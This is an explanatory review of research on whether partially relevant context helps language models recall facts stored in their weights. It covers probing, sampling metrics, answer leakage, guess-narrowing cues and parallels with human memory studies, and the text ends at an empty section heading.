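# Whether partially relevant context can make a language model recall facts it already stores

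## Background: stored facts, prompts and recall

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can answer many factual questions without looking anything up, but they also get many wrong. Adding a related fact to the prompt (the text the model receives) can correct some of these errors, even though the added fact does not contain the answer.

In an invented example, a user asks a model, "Who designed the Marlow Street Library?" and the model replies "Edwin Hale". The correct answer is Ruth Calloway. The user starts a new conversation and puts one sentence before the same question: "The Marlow Street Library opened in 1931 on the site of a tram depot." The model now replies "Ruth Calloway". A reader who had never heard of the library could not work out the designer's name from the added sentence. The sentence may have helped the model recall a name it already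 stored, or the model may have made a lucky guess, since the date rules out every architect who was not working around 1931.

The tram-depot sentence is a cue, meaning anything added to the prompt, or to the start of the answer, that may help the model recall a fact. It is the kind of cue called partially relevant context, which is text related to a question that neither states the answer nor gives enough information to infer it.

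### How a language model produces an answer

A language model is a neural network whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers called weights. Developers set the weights by training the network to predict text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. The weights come to store facts as a by-product of this training, because a network that has learned who designed a particular library will better predict the token after "designed by". Parametric knowledge is factual information held in the weights rather than given in the prompt. The weights contain no searchable list of facts, so researchers have to infer whether a model stores a particular fact.

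To answer a question, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, picks one, appends it to the text and repeats the computation with the longer text. If each name in the example is one token, the probability of "Ruth Calloway" is the probability of "Ruth" multiplied by the probability of "Calloway" given "Ruth". Suppose the model gives "Edwin" a probability of 0.4 and "Ruth" 0.2. Greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable token, will write "Edwin" and continue from there, even if the model would be almost certain of "Calloway" after "Ruth". *On the Tip of the Tongue* (Sok, Yeom and colleagues, 2026) builds its experiments on the fact that once the model has written a wrong first token, everything it writes afterwards has to follow from that token.

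Many systems instead use sampling, drawing each token at random in proportion to its probability. A setting called temperature controls how likely the draw is to pick less probable tokens. The program divides the network's raw scores by the temperature before turning them into probabilities, which raises the ratio between any two probabilities to the power of one over the temperature. "Edwin" is twice as probable as "Ruth" at a temperature of 1, four times as probable at 0.5, and about 1.4 times as probable at 2.

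With sampling, a model can answer the same question wrongly once and correctly the next time. Researchers therefore often report pass@k, the probability that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. If each independent sample has a probability p of being correct, pass@k equals 1 − (1 − p)^k. A model that gives the right name 5% of the time has a 64% chance of producing it at least once in twenty samples, so one wrong answer is weak evidence that the fact is missing. A correct answer among many samples is also weak evidence that the fact is stored, because a program that guessed at random among twenty equally likely names would reach the same 64%.

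### Closed books, retrieved documents and chains of facts

A closed-book question is a factual question that the model must answer without documents or search. A widely used commercial alternative is retrieval-augmented generation, in which a search system finds relevant passages and adds them to the prompt. In their survey *Memory in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) explain that this lets developers update the documents without changing the weights and lets users trace an answer to its source. It also introduces the search system's mistakes. To separate what a model can do from what information it has, Zhang and colleagues propose running the same questions with the weights alone, with a fixed set of documents, and with live search.

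Search systems often return text that is on the subject but does not contain the answer, so partially relevant context matters in practice. Yan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Prompting Large Language Models with Partial Knowledge for Answering Questions*, call using such text a key challenge for retrieval systems, especially when the collection being searched is incomplete.

Much of this research takes its facts from knowledge graphs, which are databases of triples. Each triple states a fact as a subject, relation and object, such as "Marlow Street Library, designed by, Ruth Calloway". Wikidata, the database that accompanies Wikipedia, is a large public example. The format suits experiments because researchers can remove the triple that holds the answer and give the model the neighbouring triples. They can also easily build multi-hop questions, which require two or more facts in sequence.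 Answering "In which city was the designer of the Marlow Street Library born?" requires finding the designer's name and then the designer's birthplace. The triple that links the library to Calloway is the bridging fact, because it connects the entity named in the question to the entity that leads to the answer.

"Edwin Hale" is a hallucination, a false statement that the model presents as fact. The term applies whatever the cause. If the weights never stored Calloway's name in connection with the library, the error is an encoding failure. If they did and the model still wrote "Edwin Hale", the error is a recall failure, and Calloway's name was latent knowledge, a fact the model stores but does not state when asked directly. The output looks the same in both cases, but an encoding failure calls for more training or a retrieved document, while a recall failure calls for a better way of asking.

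### Available and accessible memories

Psychologists faced the same ambiguity in people sixty years ago. They divide remembering into encoding (the initial learning), storage and retrieval. According to Noba's introductory text *Memory (Encoding, Storage, Retrieval)*, it is often hard to tell which stage failed when someone forgets. Many later researchers adopted two terms from Tulving and Pearlstone's (1966) *Availability Versus Accessibility of Information in Memory for Words*. Information is available if a trace of it remains in memory, and accessible if the person can retrieve it under the test conditions.

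Their experiment had to deal with most of the difficulties that arise with language models. High-school students in the Toronto area (929 in the final data) heard lists of 12, 24 or 48 words grouped under category names, such as "weapons" followed by "bomb" and "cannon". In each class, half the students then wrote down what they remembered on numbered blank lines, while the other half had the category names printed on the answer sheet. Everything up to the test was the same for both halves, so a difference in scores had to come from retrieval. The students with category names recalled more words from every list, though for one short list the gap was too small to be reliable. The gap was widest for the list of 48 words in 48 categories, where they recalled 19.8 more words on average, an advantage of 126%. When the students who had worked from blank lines later received the category names,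 they remembered additional words from every list except that short one.

Tulving and Pearlstone checked whether guessing could explain the benefit of cues, since a student given the cue "weapons" might write "bomb" without remembering it from the list. They used the list on which cues made the smallest reliable difference. Students with cues wrote down 3.1 more words than students without them, and got 1.7 more correct. According to published norms, a person who hears one of these categories names the particular word on the list 5.2% of the time on average. Guessing should therefore have added only about 0.16 correct words, a tenth of the 1.7 observed.

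The argument works because the experimenters had read the words aloud a few minutes earlier and could assume that the students had taken in each one. Researchers who test a language model can rarely make that assumption. They may not know whether the fact appeared in the training text, and even if it did, the model may not have retained it. They therefore have to rely more on any gain after a cue as evidence that the fact was stored.

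Three other ideas from the study of human memory recur in the literature on language models:

- Spreading activation is a theory that Collins and Loftus (1975) developed from earlier work by Quillian. It treats memory as a network of concepts in which activation travels outward from the concepts a person is thinking about, so that related ones become easier to retrieve.
- Encoding specificity, a principle that Tulving and Thomson set out in 1973, holds that a cue works to the extent that it matches what the person stored. In Thomson (1984), in *This Week's Citation Classic*, a short memoir of the research, the telling result is that weak associates helped people recall words if they had seen the two together, while strong associates they had not seen did not help.
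- The tip-of-the-tongue state is the failure to produce a word that one knows and feels about to recall. Brown and McNeill, in *The “Tip of the Tongue” Phenomenon* (1966), induced 360 such states by reading out definitions of uncommon words, and found that people who were searching for a word they did know guessed its first letter correctly 57% of the time.

The analogy with human recall is attractive in the Marlow Street case because a neighbouring fact might work like a neighbouring concept, and the first token of an answer like the first letter of a lost word. Sok and colleagues, who test first tokens, call the human case a "motivating analogy" and disclaim any shared mechanism. Yan and colleagues go further, writing that the effect they observe "closely mirrors" spreading activation, but they count correct answers, which cannot show that activation spreads through a network of concepts.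 The analogy with tip-of-the-tongue states is also incomplete. Cleary and Schwartz (2025), in *Introduction and History of Research on Tip-of-the-Tongue States*, define that state as a subjective feeling about retrieval, and a model's wrong answer is not evidence of a feeling.

### Early tests of factual knowledge in language models

Petroni, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2019), in *Language Models as Knowledge Bases?*, turned triples into sentences with a gap, such as "Dante was born in ___", and counted a model as knowing a fact if it filled the gap correctly. Their test set, LAMA, became a standard one. The larger version of BERT, a 2018 Google model that fills gaps anywhere in a sentence, ranked the right word first for 32.3% of about 34,000 Wikidata facts. Always giving the most common answer for each relation scored 22.0%, so a good part of BERT's score required no knowledge of the particular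 subject. Petroni and colleagues cautioned that BERT might have learned which words tend to occur together. They also noticed that some wordings worked better than others, and concluded that testing one fixed wording per relation gives only a lower bound on what a model knows.

Within months, *How Can We Know What Language Models Know?* (Jiang, Xu and colleagues, 2019) showed how loose that bound was. It tested alternative wordings collected from Wikipedia and others produced by translating prompts into German and back. For the smaller version of BERT, a weighted combination of prompts raised accuracy from 31.1% to 39.6%. Changing "plays in" to "plays at" in the template for athletes' positions raised accuracy on that relation by 23.2 percentage points. If a fact counts as known when any one of about forty wordings elicits it, the total reaches 52.6%, although more attempts also make a lucky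 guess more likely.

Rewording a question adds no information about its subject, so these gains look like better access to facts already in the weights. Some of them, however, probably came from prompts that favoured common answers. For the relation "native language", more than half of the correct answers in the data were French, so a prompt that nudges the model towards French will score well even on people the model has no information about. Jiang and colleagues therefore also averaged accuracy over distinct answers, so that French counted once however often it was correct. On that measure, the same combination of prompts raised the score from 22.8% to 26.6%, less than half the original gain in percentage points. There was still an improvement on a harder version of the test, which excluded facts that a model could guess from the form of a name, such as an Italian birthplace for someone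 with an Italian-sounding name.

Other researchers changed the text around the question. *How Context Affects Language Models' Factual Predictions* (2020) added passages before LAMA's sentences and tested how the predictions changed. The review *Relational World Knowledge Representation in Contextual Language Models* (2021) reports that BERT's accuracy fell steeply when experimenters inserted irrelevant statements.

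The effect of adding text to a prompt is harder to interpret than the effect of rewording it, because added text brings in information. The sentence about the tram depot may have helped the model recall a name it had stored, or it may have made "Ruth Calloway" a better guess. So when a model answers correctly only after a cue, the gain may not show that the fact was already in its weights.

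## What it means for a model to store a fact it does not state

Researchers look for three main kinds of indirect evidence that a model stores a fact. They search the network's internal computation for a signal that separates right answers from wrong ones, look for a prompt that gets the model to produce the fact, or show the model several answers and check whether it identifies the right one. These methods can give different results for the same model and fact.

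### Three criteria for a stored fact

Under the internal criterion, a model stores a fact if its intermediate computations distinguish the right answer from wrong ones. Each layer of a language model produces a list of numbers, called a hidden state, for every token. Researchers give the model questions paired with right or wrong answers, record the hidden states, and train a small classifier, called a probe, to tell from them whether the answer is right. This requires labelled examples and access to the hidden states, which researchers outside the model's developer have only if the weights are public. They may count a fact as stored when it isn't if the probe has picked up something that merely accompanies correctness, such as the length of the answer. They may also miss a stored fact if the network holds it in a form that a simple classifier cannot extract.

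Under the behavioural criterion, a model stores a fact if it produces the fact under some favourable prompt. Researchers need only send prompts and check replies. WikiProfile, a benchmark built on the passages that facts came from, uses this criterion, as does the gap-filling test of Petroni and colleagues. Fierro, Dhar and colleagues (2024), in *Defining Knowledge*, point out that the gap-filling test credits a model with a fact if a single wording works. A model can therefore pass by a lucky guess, and a prompt can also give the answer away. Failure to find a prompt that works is weak evidence that the model lacks the fact, since no one can try every prompt.

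Philosophers have long wanted a definition of knowledge that excludes lucky guesses. One of the five definitions that Fierro and colleagues adapt to language models excludes them by requiring a belief to fit with related beliefs. A model fails this requirement if it names Ruth Calloway as the designer of the Marlow Street Library but gives Calloway's birth year as 1935, four years after the library opened. Such a model may well have guessed the designer's name.

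Under the recognition criterion, a model stores a fact if it picks the right answer from a set of alternatives, or correctly judges a proposed answer true or false. Sok and colleagues apply this criterion to the first tokens of answers. The wrong answers must be plausible, because a model offered "Ruth Calloway", "Lake Geneva" and "1931" can pick out the designer without any information about the library. The test also puts the right answer in the prompt, so a model can pass without being able to produce the name unaided. A model can also fail for reasons unrelated to the fact, for example because it judges every proposed answer true.

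### Looking below the first answer

A fact that a model does not state may still appear among the tokens it ranked just below the one it wrote. In *Are LLMs Really Not Knowledgeable?*, Tao, Wang and colleagues (2024) asked nine models questions based on DBpedia, a knowledge graph derived from Wikipedia, and checked whether the right answer was among the k most probable tokens. Llama3-8B, a model from Meta, ranked the right answer first for 17.2% of questions and in the top five for 57.9%. The paper's detailed tables give lower top-five figures for the same model, from 36.9% for obscure subjects to 48.3% for popular ones. Tao and colleagues concluded that models store many more facts than their accuracy suggests. In their example, a model names Seattle as the capital of Washington State while also giving "Olympia" a high probability.

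A hit in the top five may show only that the model has identified the type of answer the question calls for. A model that has stored nothing about the capital, but has identified the answer as a city in Washington State, will spread its probability over several such cities. If it ranks the capital and nine other cities at random, the capital lands in the top five half the time. The scoring rule makes hits easier still, because Tao and colleagues accepted any token that shared three consecutive characters with the answer. "San" would count as a hit for San Diego, San Jose and San Antonio. Qwen2-1.5B, the smallest model in the study, answered only about 1% of the DBpedia questions correctly, yet its hit rate with k set to 100 was between 70.8% and 75.3%.

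Tao and colleagues defend the measure partly by arguing that it ranks models differently than accuracy does, but a measure of guessing would also rank them differently. A better check would count how often the top five tokens for one question contain the answer to a different question of the same type, such as "What is the capital of Oregon?"

Their experiment with the word "unsure" is more persuasive. The prompt told the models to say "unsure" if they did not know the answer. When the researchers blocked that reply and made each model continue from its best remaining token, Llama3-70B's accuracy on popular DBpedia subjects rose from 11.2% to 23.0%. Some of the gain may still come from guesses the model would otherwise have withheld.

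### Ranking right answers above wrong ones

*Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025) scores whole answers instead of single tokens. It defines a model's knowledge of a fact, K, relative to a scoring method, which is any procedure that uses the model to give each proposed answer a number. The paper pairs each correct wording with each plausible wrong answer of the same type, and K is the share of pairs in which the correct wording scores higher. A tie counts as a failure, and a K of 1 means full knowledge. The definition also averages over phrasings of the question, but the experiment used only one to save computation.

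Suppose there are two correct wordings for the library's designer and three wrong answers, which makes six pairs of one correct and one wrong answer. The scores below are invented examples for three methods.

| Answer | Correct? | Probability of writing it | Probability of judging it correct | Probe's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edwin Hale | no | 0.39 | 0.80 | 0.30 |
| Ruth Calloway | yes | 0.19 | 0.90 | 0.60 |
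| Martin Voss | no | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Clara Dunne | no | 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| R. Calloway | yes | 0.01 | 0.70 | 0.40 |
| **K** | | 2/6 = 0.33 | 5/6 = 0.83 | 6/6 = 1 |

When writing an answer, the model gives "Ruth Calloway" a higher probability than Voss and Dunne but a lower one than Hale, and it gives "R. Calloway" a lower probability than all three. When the model instead judges each proposed answer, it orders every pair correctly except "R. Calloway" and Hale. The probe orders every pair correctly.

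Gekhman and colleagues call a scoring method external if it uses only the model's output probabilities, and internal if it can also use hidden states. They say a model has hidden knowledge of a set of facts if an internal method gives a higher average K than every external method, by more than chance would explain. No one can try every external method, so they used three: the probability of writing the answer, that probability adjusted for length, and P(True), the probability that the model calls a proposed answer correct when asked.

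The researchers tested Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B on about 1,700 closed-book questions each. The questions asked for a person's spouse, a product's manufacturer, a musician's record label or a book's author. For each question, they collected one greedy answer and 1,000 sampled answers. The correct answer was missing for 64% of questions, so they added it from the database. They used a separate language model to label each answer as correct or incorrect, checked 1,080 of its labels by hand, and estimated its accuracy at above 99%. Their internal method was a probe trained on 2,000 other questions.

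The probe gave a higher K than any external method for all three models on all four kinds of question. The average relative gap was 40%, equivalent to a K of 0.7 compared with 0.5. It was 57% for Gemma but only 14% for Llama. P(True) was always the best external method, so the models were better at judging answers than at producing them.

For 56% of questions, all 1,000 samples were wrong. For 9% of questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above every wrong candidate, even though the model had not written it in any sample. A model with a 0.3% chance of writing the right answer would miss it in all 1,000 samples only about 5% of the time, so the true chance in most of these cases is probably lower. Counting only cases where the model also gave the database's answer a probability below 1% reduces the share from 9% to 7.2%. Luck is unlikely to explain much of this, because the paper's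 counts imply an average of more than 200 distinct candidates for each question about a spouse, and a random ranking would rarely put the right one first.

Repeated sampling, a common form of the behavioural criterion, would class all these facts as missing. It can also overcount stored facts. The models wrote a correct answer at least once in 1,000 samples for 44.3% of questions, but selecting the sample the probe scored highest gave the right answer for only 23.7%, compared with 21.2% for greedy decoding. Gekhman and colleagues suggest that some of the correct answers the probe did not select were guesses.

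### What a probe learns from its labels

A probe is itself a trained model, so its success may come more from its training labels than from the network it reads. For example, it might have learned the facts themselves from those labels. Gekhman and colleagues guarded against this by removing every test question from the training data. For questions about marriages, they also made sure that nobody named in a training question was the answer to a test question, or the reverse. Halving the training data made little difference to the probe's performance, which would be surprising if the probe had been learning the facts from that data. *Correctness Is a Direction* (2026) reports that an internal scorer built from fifty labelled examples beat answer probabilities by up to 32 percentage points on factual benchmarks. Fifty examples cannot teach a scorer the answers to hundreds of unrelated questions.

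A probe could instead learn what type of answer a question needs and, for example, rank any person's name above any place name when the question asks for a person. That would help little in this experiment, because the wrong candidates come from the model's own attempts at the question and are mostly of the right type. Learning which questions are easy wouldn't help either, because every comparison is between two answers to the same question.

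Question difficulty is a serious problem for a different kind of probe, which predicts whether a model will answer correctly. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) reports that hidden states improved these predictions by at most about three percentage points over features of the prompt. Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026), in *Masked by Consensus*, found that they could predict one model's errors about as well from another model's hidden states, largely because models tend to fail on the same questions. On questions that only one of the two models got right, a model's own hidden states had an advantage of about 5% for factual questions and none for mathematics. This is modest evidence of a signal specific to what each model has stored.

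It is harder to rule out that probes rely on the surface form of the answers. In one experiment in *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026), a probe picked a correct answer from four samples on 34 of 39 questions, compared with 23 expected by chance. A selector that used only surface features, such as the answer's length and whether it contained a final-answer line, succeeded on 35. *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (Villuri, Shaik and Doboli, 2026) likewise found that ten visible features of written conclusions predicted correctness at least as well as probes did.

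The names in *Inside-Out* offer fewer such clues than a written argument, but their wording could still help the probe identify correct answers. The correct answers in the probe's training data matched the database's wording exactly, while the wrong ones were sampled at a high temperature, which tends to produce messier text. The correct answers that the researchers added by hand also came straight from the database. Part of the probe's score could therefore come from favouring answers that look like database entries. This could affect the 9% figure most, because it depends on the answers added by hand. Adding wrong names from the same database, in the same format, would test for this effect.

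The scorer in *Correctness Is a Direction* finds a direction in the space of hidden states along which correct and incorrect answers differ. In four of the five models, the directions for different tasks were almost at right angles. If a network had a single general marker of correctness, scorers trained on different tasks should find roughly the same direction. The scorers may instead be detecting different kinds of knowledge, or clues specific to each dataset.

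### Hard cases

Suppose the fact is whether Ruth Calloway designed the library. A model that answers "yes" or "no" at random will be right at least once in five tries 97% of the time, so meeting the behavioural criterion shows almost nothing. Ranking the answers does little better, because there are only two to order and a random order is right half the time. Researchers can only judge such facts by testing many together, and then a model's general preference for "yes" can hide what it has computed.

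In an extreme example, Villuri and colleagues gave Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model, 1,200 logical conclusions, half of them valid, and asked whether each followed from its premises. The model answered "yes" every time, so its accuracy was exactly 50%. But when a valid conclusion was compared with an invalid one, the model's score for "yes" exceeded its score for "no" by a larger margin for the valid conclusion 88.7% of the time. Adjusting one number, the margin required for a "yes", raised accuracy to 81%. A probe ordered 96.4% of the comparisons correctly, 7.6 percentage points more than the output scores did. For a model with 8 billion weights, the probe's advantage was only 0.8 points.

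These verdicts depend on premises in the prompt, so the experiment does not directly test stored facts. It does show that comparing a probe with a model's stated answers can greatly exaggerate how much is hidden. However, a misplaced cut-off cannot explain the gap in *Inside-Out*, because Gekhman and colleagues compared the probe with a ranking by P(True), and moving a cut-off does not change a ranking.

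All three criteria are less reliable for facts with few possible answers. A random scorer ranks the right answer first among four candidates a quarter of the time, and a scorer that favours common answers does better. For this reason, Gekhman and colleagues left out relations such as capital city, profession and the language of a book. Researchers who need to include such facts can hide the subject's name and ask again. If the model gives the same answer, that answer is weak evidence that it stores the fact. Fierro and colleagues describe a filter of this kind, which discards facts that a model can predict without critical parts of the input.

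In the third case, the model produces a fact only when the prompt states part of it. Suppose it names Calloway only after the prompt says that the designer's first name was Ruth. This meets the behavioural criterion, but the cue also makes the answer easier to guess. If there were 200 plausible architects and four were called Ruth, the cue would raise the success rate of a blind guess from 0.5% to 25%. A model that then writes "Calloway" 25% of the time does no better than guessing, while one that does so 90% of the time has another source of information. A recognition test would have to use other Ruths as the wrong answers. An internal test could avoid the problem by scoring the candidates without the cue.

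The worked example in *Inside-Out* has a similar flaw. The question was which company produced the Volvo B58, a bus. Gemma gave "BMW" a probability of 0.761, and BMW does make an engine called the B58. "Volvo Buses" never appeared in 1,000 samples, but the probe ranked both it and "Volvo" above all four wrong answers. The probe therefore ordered all eight pairs of right and wrong answers correctly, while P(True) ordered five correctly. But a rule that prefers answers sharing a word with the question would also get all eight, so the example cannot show that the probe read a stored fact.

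### A state of the weights or a disposition to answer

The choice of criterion depends partly on what "stores" means. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006) describes a similar disagreement about people. Representationalists think that believing something means having a representation of it in the mind, ready for use. Dispositionalists think it means being prone to speak and act in certain ways, whatever is going on inside. Similarly, saying that a language model stores a fact can mean that its weights are in a certain state, or that it will answer correctly when given certain prompts.

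Defining parametric knowledge as information held in the weights treats it as a state of the model. Under this definition, a model can store a fact even if no prompt would ever bring it out, and a correct answer after a cue is evidence that the model stored the fact before the cue. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, suggests that a network would encode its inactive beliefs in the weights and its active ones in the activations, the numbers it computes while processing a particular text. Probes also provide indirect evidence of stored facts, because they read hidden states, which are activations, and so detect what a question and a proposed answer have activated.

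Many representationalists would require more than a detectable trace of a fact before saying that a model believes it. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) describes the view that an internal state must also play the right causal role to count as a belief, and *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) emphasizes whether a representation of truth helps guide the model's outputs. If the probe in *Inside-Out* detects a signal that doesn't affect what the model writes, the network contains information about the answer but, on this view, does not believe it.

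If storing a fact is a disposition to state it when prompted, a correct answer after a cue is part of what it means to store the fact, rather than evidence of something else. We then have to decide which prompts count. If every prompt counts, a model stores any fact that its user has just typed in. A workable definition would count only prompts from which a reader who didn't know the fact couldn't work out the answer. Even then, a model may answer "Calloway" to one wording of a question and "Hale" to another, so storage becomes a matter of degree.

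Inference also becomes harder to separate from storage. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, someone who believes that there are eight planets also believes that there are fewer than eleven, but has probably never stored the second belief separately. Some philosophers call such a belief implicit if the person can quickly derive it from something they have stored. A model that quickly derives the designer's name from other facts in its weights would have the same disposition as a model that had stored the name.

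A user who wants a correct answer needs to know how the model will respond to the prompts they are likely to write. A developer trying to keep private information out of a model's answers also has reason to care what the weights store, because, as Gekhman and colleagues warn, facts that the model does not normally express could surface unexpectedly. Researchers could investigate what the weights store by adapting a test of human memory. People who can no longer recall a list of word pairs may still find those pairs easier to learn a second time, which shows that some memory of them remained. Researchers could briefly train a model on facts it fails to state and on invented facts of equal difficulty, then compare how quickly it learns each set.

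## How recall differs from reading, inferring or guessing the answer

A model may recall or guess the designer's name. If it receives an extra sentence, it may also be able to copy the name from that sentence or infer it, depending on what the sentence contains.

### Four kinds of context

Yan and colleagues sort the text retrieved by a search system by how much it reveals about the answer. Explicit evidence states the answer, while an implicit clue lets a reader infer it. All other text is insufficient to answer the question and is either partially relevant or irrelevant. The table gives an example of each for the question "Who designed the Marlow Street Library?"

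| Kind of context | Example | What a reader who has never heard of the library can do |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit evidence | "Ruth Calloway designed the Marlow Street Library." | Copy the name |
| Implicit clue | "Only Ruth Calloway and Edwin Hale submitted designs for the library, and the council rejected Hale's." | Infer the name |
| Partially relevant | "The Marlow Street Library opened in 1931 on the site of a tram depot." | Guess, with slightly better odds |
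| Irrelevant | "Copper melts at about 1,085°C." | Guess, with the same odds as before |

The borders between these kinds are blurry. Suppose Calloway later practised under the name Ruth Ashdown. "Ruth Ashdown designed the Marlow Street Library" is then explicit evidence, but a program that searches cues for "Calloway" will miss it.

A list with one gap is harder to classify because it can be partially relevant for one reader and an implicit clue for another. A text might say, for example, "The city's three architects designed one library each. Hale designed Station Road and Voss designed Mill Lane." Someone who doesn't know the third architect's name cannot say who designed the third library. A model that stores all three names can work it out by elimination, even if it stores nothing about who designed which library.

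A cue can also specify the type of answer. "The council hired one person, not a firm, to design the library" will help a model that would otherwise name a firm, even though it does not favour any particular person.

Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Sufficient Context*, formally define a context as sufficient if some plausible answer to the question follows from the information in it. In their example, "Ali lives in Paris" does not settle which country Ali lives in, because there is a Paris in Texas. Adding that Ali took a train from Paris to Marseille settles it, but only for a reader who knows some geography. *Knowing What's Missing* (2025) describes a method for judging sufficiency that did poorly on two benchmarks, and attributes the poor results largely to the subjective definition of sufficiency.

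Joren and colleagues labelled 115 difficult examples by hand, recording whether the context was sufficient to answer the question. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro matched their labels 93% of the time, while checking whether the context contained the correct answer matched them 81% of the time. When the context was insufficient, leading models still answered between 35% and 62% of questions correctly. Joren and colleagues think the models already knew most of these answers. But many correct answers remained after they removed the questions that a model could answer without context. Some of the remaining questions had only two possible answers, and in other cases the model supplied a missing connection from its own knowledge.

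### Cues that leak or imply the answer

Researchers usually guard against answer leakage by discarding every cue that contains the answer, as Yan and colleagues did with their triples, but this misses aliases and paraphrases. *WikiHint* (2024), a dataset of hints for factual questions, instead compares the meaning of each word in a hint with the meaning of the answer. This can catch a synonym but may not connect two surnames of the same person. Automatic leakage scores also agree only moderately with human ratings. *HintEval* (2025), a toolkit for evaluating hints, reports a correlation of 0.53 between the two.

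A prompt can also leak the answer through several scattered words. In *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*, Cooper (2026) criticises a study that gave models detailed summaries of passages from books and counted runs of five or more words that matched the originals. The study ignored any five-word run that also appeared in the summary. In Cooper's invented example, a summary mentions Frodo, "his companion Sam" and a trip "down to the marsh". The model then writes "Frodo and Sam went down to the marsh", which matches eight words of the book. The study's method would count all eight words because no five-word run in them appears in the summary, even though the summary supplied every distinctive word.

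Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Answer-Centric or Reasoning-Driven?*, measured how much help remains after an answer is hidden. They used 158 reasoning problems and varied how visible the answer was in the prompt. The five models tested at every level averaged:

- 89.5% when the prompt stated the answer
- 77.0% when the answer appeared inside a worked solution
- 57.9% when a placeholder replaced the answer in that solution
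- 46.5% when the researchers also cut every sentence that gave the answer away
- 28.6% with the problem alone

Hiding only the answer therefore left a gain of 29 percentage points, and cutting the revealing sentences left 18. Much of the remaining gain may be legitimate help, since a worked solution shows how to solve the problem. These tests also measured reasoning, not recall of stored facts. Still, a recall study that deletes only the answer's name could leave much of the information in place.

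Cao, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledgeable or Educated Guess?*, found a similar pattern with facts. They gave BERT a retrieved passage before each fill-in-the-blank sentence in LAMA. Accuracy rose by 29.3 points when the passage contained the answer and fell by 2.1 points when it did not. They then masked the answer wherever it appeared in a passage. Overall accuracy was 35.7%, compared with 30.4% without passages and 41.4% with intact ones. Most of the remaining gain came from passages in which BERT could work out the masked word, where accuracy rose by 21.2 points, compared with 7.0 for the others.

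Cao and colleagues use the term implicit leakage for cases where a model can work out a hidden answer from the rest of the passage, but their test cannot separate leakage from recall. If the passage says "Jobs was from ___", BERT might fill the gap using the rest of the passage or what it has stored about Steve Jobs. Hiding the name "Jobs" throughout the passage would help distinguish the two, because a model that can still fill the gap is probably relying on the passage.

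A model can infer the answer from a cue that contains no part of it by combining the cue with other stored facts. If the question is who designed a building, the cue "The same architect designed the Fenwick Baths" lets the model infer the answer if it has stored the name of the baths' architect. Researchers can test the model on such related facts beforehand and drop any cue that would allow this, but they will miss inferences that they didn't think of or that rely on facts missing from their database.

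Another approach is to ask for a detail that reasoning could hardly supply. *Identity or Evidence?* (2026) tested whether a model's predictions about entries in a life-science benchmark were really memories of a database. The researchers asked the model what the database recorded, gave it no evidence, and allowed it to answer "unknown". The model gave a definite answer for 238 entries, and 94% of these answers matched its predictions. Its figures for how many programmes the database listed for each entry also correlated with the true counts (0.65). General knowledge of biology might suggest whether a programme would advance, but not how many programmes one database lists. Well-known entries may have more programmes, which could help the model guess the counts, so the researchers checked that the correlation also held among entries of similar prominence.

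### Cues that narrow the guess

Suppose 100 architects are equally likely to have designed a library, and its opening date rules out 95 of them. A guess among the remaining five is right 20% of the time, up from 1% without the date. On 1,000 questions like this, a model that stores none of the answers would go from about 10 correct answers to about 200. A researcher who counted every new correct answer as a recovered memory would wrongly report about 190 to 200 recoveries.

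*Context Convergence Improves Answering Inferential Questions* (Mozafari, Piryani and Jatowt, 2026) measures narrowing with a score called convergence. A language model lists up to 20 candidate answers and judges which fit a hint. A hint that fits the correct answer scores 1 − (V − 1)/C, where C is the number of candidates and V is the number that fit. By this formula, the opening date would score 1 − 4/100 = 0.96.

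Researchers tested six small models on 2,000 trivia questions, using hints that did not state the answers. They chose small models because larger ones have often memorised the answers. Hints with high convergence, meaning they exclude more candidate answers, raised the share of correct answers by 5.7 to 8.8 percentage points compared with low-convergence hints. In studies of recall, one cue may therefore work better than another only because it excludes more candidates.

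Comparing cues with equal convergence would help, but the score's reliability depends on the list of candidate answers. *TriviaHG* (2024), the dataset behind these questions, notes that a question whose answer is a weekday has only seven candidates. It is also difficult to change how much a cue narrows the candidates without changing something else. The only consistent relationship that *HintEval* found among its five measures of hint quality was that hints with higher convergence leaked more of the answer.

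Candidate answers are rarely equally likely, so counting them can give the wrong chance rate. *Phantom Evidence* (2026), on false positives in AI-assisted science, recommends measuring that rate with a negative control, a test in which the effect under study cannot occur. Here, the control can be a model that does not store the fact. If that model picks the right architect half the time, the chance rate is 50%, even if five names remain on the list.

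One way to estimate the chance rate is to keep the cue but hide the subject, as in "This library opened in 1931 on the site of a tram depot. Who designed it?" This can underestimate guessing, because a name such as "Marlow Street" may itself suggest a country. *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?* (2024) takes a related precaution by excluding questions that models are prone to answer from only part of the text. For cues that supply the start of an answer, Sok and colleagues compare the correct start with an incorrect one of the same type and similar probability.

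Cao and colleagues devised a control for cues that reveal what type of answer is needed. They gave BERT ten completed examples before each gap-filling sentence. For instance, "Obama was born in Hawaii" might come before a question about someone else's birthplace. The examples raised BERT's accuracy from 30.4% to 36.2%. The researchers then ranked the correct answer only against other answers of the same type. Its rank improved for 33% of questions, worsened for 31% and stayed the same for 35%, so the examples had mainly taught BERT what type of answer to give. This control would miss a cue that narrows the choice within a type, as the library's opening date does.

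### Gains that don't depend on what the cue says

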